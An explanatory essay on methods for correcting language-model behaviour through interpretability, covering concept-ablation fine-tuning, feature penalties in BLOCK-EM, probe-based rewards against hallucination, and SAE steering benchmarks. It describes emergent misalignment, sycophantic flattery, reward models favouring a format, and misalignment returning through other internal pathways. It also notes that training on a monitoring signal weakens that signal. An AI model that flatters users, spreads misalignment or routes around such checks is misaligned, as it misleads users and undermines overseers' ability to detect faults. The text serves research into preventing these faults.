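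Researchers were studying how to give language models feedback on their reasons before ChatGPT existed. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets people object to an explanation in ordinary language without having to say how to fix it.

The task was to decide whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. For example, if the ocean causes erosion, "waves are bigger" strengthens the hypothesis that rocks will become smaller, while "no waves" weakens it. A language model explained each case by drawing a graph of causes and effects. Two people checked 100 of these graphs and found that 70% repeated the same information in several nodes. The feedback was a sentence that identified the overlapping nodes, and a second model, the corrector, used it to rewrite the graph.

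People found it tiring to compare so many nodes, so the researchers wrote a simple program that produced the feedback instead by looking for shared words. The corrector learned from better graphs that another version of the first model had generated, rather than from faulty graphs that people had rewritten.

The corrector reduced the average number of repeated nodes from 2.11 to 1.25 per graph. The researchers then trained classifiers to do the task with and without the graphs. Accuracy was 82.0% with no graph, 82.5% with the original graphs and 83.3% with the corrected ones. The paper reports the full gain of 1.2 points over using no graph, but the correction added only about 0.7 of that.

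The feedback changed the explanations and, through them, some of the classifier's outputs. It did not change the model that generated the original graphs, because the researchers wanted to avoid retraining it. The graphs also explained something in the world, in this case erosion, so removing a repeated node tidies the explanation but does not correct a bad reason in the model.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

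A more direct approach is to change the model's internal activity during training. As a language model processes each word, it calculates long lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as points in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as flattery often corresponds roughly to a direction in this space.

Concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such directions to control what a model learns from new data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested it against several alternatives. It works in three steps:

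1. Find one or more directions that represent the unwanted concept.
2. Train the model on the new data while removing those directions from its activity.
3. Stop removing them, and test the model on data it has not seen.

If *h* is the model's activity and *d* is a direction of length 1, the second step replaces *h* with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d.$$

For example, suppose *h* = (2, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *h* · *d* = 2, and *h*′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the direction *d*. During training, the removal also applies when the parameter updates are calculated, so using that direction more does not improve the model's performance in training.

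One purpose of CAFT is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as dangerous advice about extreme sports, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions too. In one of the nine tests by Riché and colleagues, the training data contained this advice in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Measuring both the French and the misalignment matters because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would also prevent misalignment.

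On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two than the best methods, including the researchers' own, which does roughly the opposite of CAFT. They first train a removable set of extra parameters to produce the unwanted behaviour, then keep it attached while the model learns the new task. Because the extra parameters already supply the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. The researchers discard these parameters at the end. The ranking is very uncertain because results varied a lot between tests and the confidence intervals were wide.

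A related method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction during training and removes it afterwards. Researchers had recommended it because models kept their scores on a general knowledge test. But Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that using it against sycophancy or hallucination also changed which requests models refused. A developer who checked only sycophancy and general knowledge would have missed the change in refusals.

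### Penalising features instead of removing them

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) give a fuller example of using an interpretability finding to change training. They compared a language model with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. They ran both on 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features whose activity differed most between the two.

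Some of these features might only have accompanied the misalignment, so the researchers tested whether they caused it. They strengthened each feature in the original model to see if the model began to misbehave, and weakened the same feature in the misaligned copy to see if the copy's behaviour improved. They kept a small set of features that had both effects.

They then trained the original model again with a penalty on those features. For features that promote misalignment, the objective is

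$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,E\left[\sum_k \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2\right],$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature *k* in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original. If a feature's activity was 1.0 and rises to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25 before multiplying by λ. If it falls to 0.7, there is no penalty. (A matching term covers features whose weakening promotes misalignment.) The idea resembles the right-reason loss, but the penalty applies to internal features instead of parts of the input.

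A strong penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, even though the features came only from financial advice and the test prompts differed from those used to find the features. The side effects were modest. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and performance on the training task fell by 4.1%.

However, the misalignment could return with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers to the same effect. Blocking one pathway may therefore leave the model able to use others, just as the network could still use another shortcut after one was corrected in the sleep recordings.

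Researchers also disagree about what makes a fair test. In these experiments, the model was supposed to keep giving bad advice in the subject it had trained on, without misbehaving elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this test especially demanding because the two goals conflict. Riché and colleagues argue that tests like this make any method that stops behaviour from spreading look better than it is, because they include no good behaviour that should spread. The French test avoids this problem, since the model should answer in French on every subject.

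The method also requires a misaligned copy of the model for comparison, so developers have to produce the fault before they can block it. OpenAI had two versions it could have compared in April 2025, the sycophantic update and the one before it. It is unknown whether comparing them would have revealed a few features responsible for the sycophancy.

### Internal features as rewards

Developers can also use a model's internal activity to score its answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. Checking every claim during training is expensive, but a model's activity often contains information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even when the model expresses no doubt.

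To read this information, they used probes, small classifiers that take the model's activity as input. The process had several stages:

1. Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, answered thousands of factual questions. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims with web searches, and the probes learned to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activity.
2. During reinforcement learning, when a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma reconsidered it and chose to keep, retract or correct it.
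3. Other probes, reading the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, estimated whether the retraction or correction had solved the problem. Gemma received a reward based on this estimate and on whether the text was readable and relevant.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from resolving false claims after the probes had flagged them, and 35 from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which seemed to reduce false claims in the rest of the answer. Using the trained model without the probes would therefore give only the 10% reduction.

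Even the original Gemma, when it had the probes and inserted its own corrections, achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained system achieved without inserting corrections. Much of the benefit thus came from checking and correcting individual answers as Gemma wrote them, rather than from changing its parameters.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply learned to say less. It also did about as well on standard tests. The probes cost roughly $3,800 for most of the training, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so consistent mistakes could have affected both, although the researchers also checked many results by hand.

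Prasad and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible next target but did not test it. Training a model directly on a signal that developers also use to monitor it can make that signal less informative.

Other researchers have applied SAEs to different parts of reinforcement learning. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to estimate how much credit each word or word fragment in an answer should get for the reward. Reward models, which predict what answers people will prefer, can learn to favour a particular format or style. *SteerRM* (2026) compares responses written in different formats, identifies the SAE features that respond to format, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. This is close to a feedback mask for the reward model, because it rules out a bad reason for a high score. It would be interesting to test a similar correction for flattery.

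### Whether features are good controls

All of this depends on finding directions or features that control the behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could steer a language model, that is, make it include a given concept in its answers. With an SAE, researchers steer by turning up the feature whose label matches the concept.

Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

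$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for an answer that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the question.

SAE steering scored an average of 0.165. A much simpler method, which uses the difference between the model's average activity on texts with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Just asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues caution that inaccurate labels may have lowered the SAEs' score, since turning up a feature labeled "baseball" will not help if the feature responds to something else.

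Later work supports this caution. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that researchers could close most of the gap by choosing features better. People usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but Arad and colleagues found that these texts are a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output. They recommend choosing features by that effect instead. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not ideal either, partly because an SAE can split one concept across several features.

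In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and inactive on others. On several of the sites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of extra parameters. It still worked less well than prompting.

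The two replies disagree on how informative the texts that activate a feature are. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by their effect on the output, but this helped only modestly. With good enough labels, the activating texts may be more informative than Arad and colleagues suggest.

The improvement has limits. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches between features and tags, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. Their results show that some features control behaviour effectively, but they don't show that a developer can find such a feature for any behaviour she wants to change. Sycophancy is also harder to define than baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

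These tests changed outputs without changing the parameters, so they do not directly contradict the results from BLOCK-EM, but they provide a baseline that work on training should include. If a sentence in the prompt corrects a behaviour just as well, a developer may not need to find the features. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic update by changing the system prompt. It said this quickly reduced much of the harm, but it still withdrew the model.

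### Who gives the correction

In these cases, researchers rather than users usually decide what is wrong. Researchers chose repetition as the fault in the graphs, bad financial advice as the source of unwanted features, and hallucination as the behaviour for the probes to detect. Gemini, rather than a user, labelled which claims were false. People's tags on Stack Exchange posts helped to label features, but they added the tags only to organise their questions. Users knowingly gave feedback on the model only in the GPT-4o case, and that feedback covered only outputs.

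This is partly because ChatGPT's users cannot inspect its internal activity, and OpenAI could hardly let each of the 500 million people who used it weekly in 2025 change the model for everyone else. Agentic interpretability might let a user question a model about its reasons, but someone would still have to translate the user's complaint into a change in training.

A candle seller can report that a chatbot flatters her about her business plan. To fix this, a developer would have to collect similar conversations, find out what causes the flattery, choose a way to reduce it, and check that the new model can still recognise a good plan.
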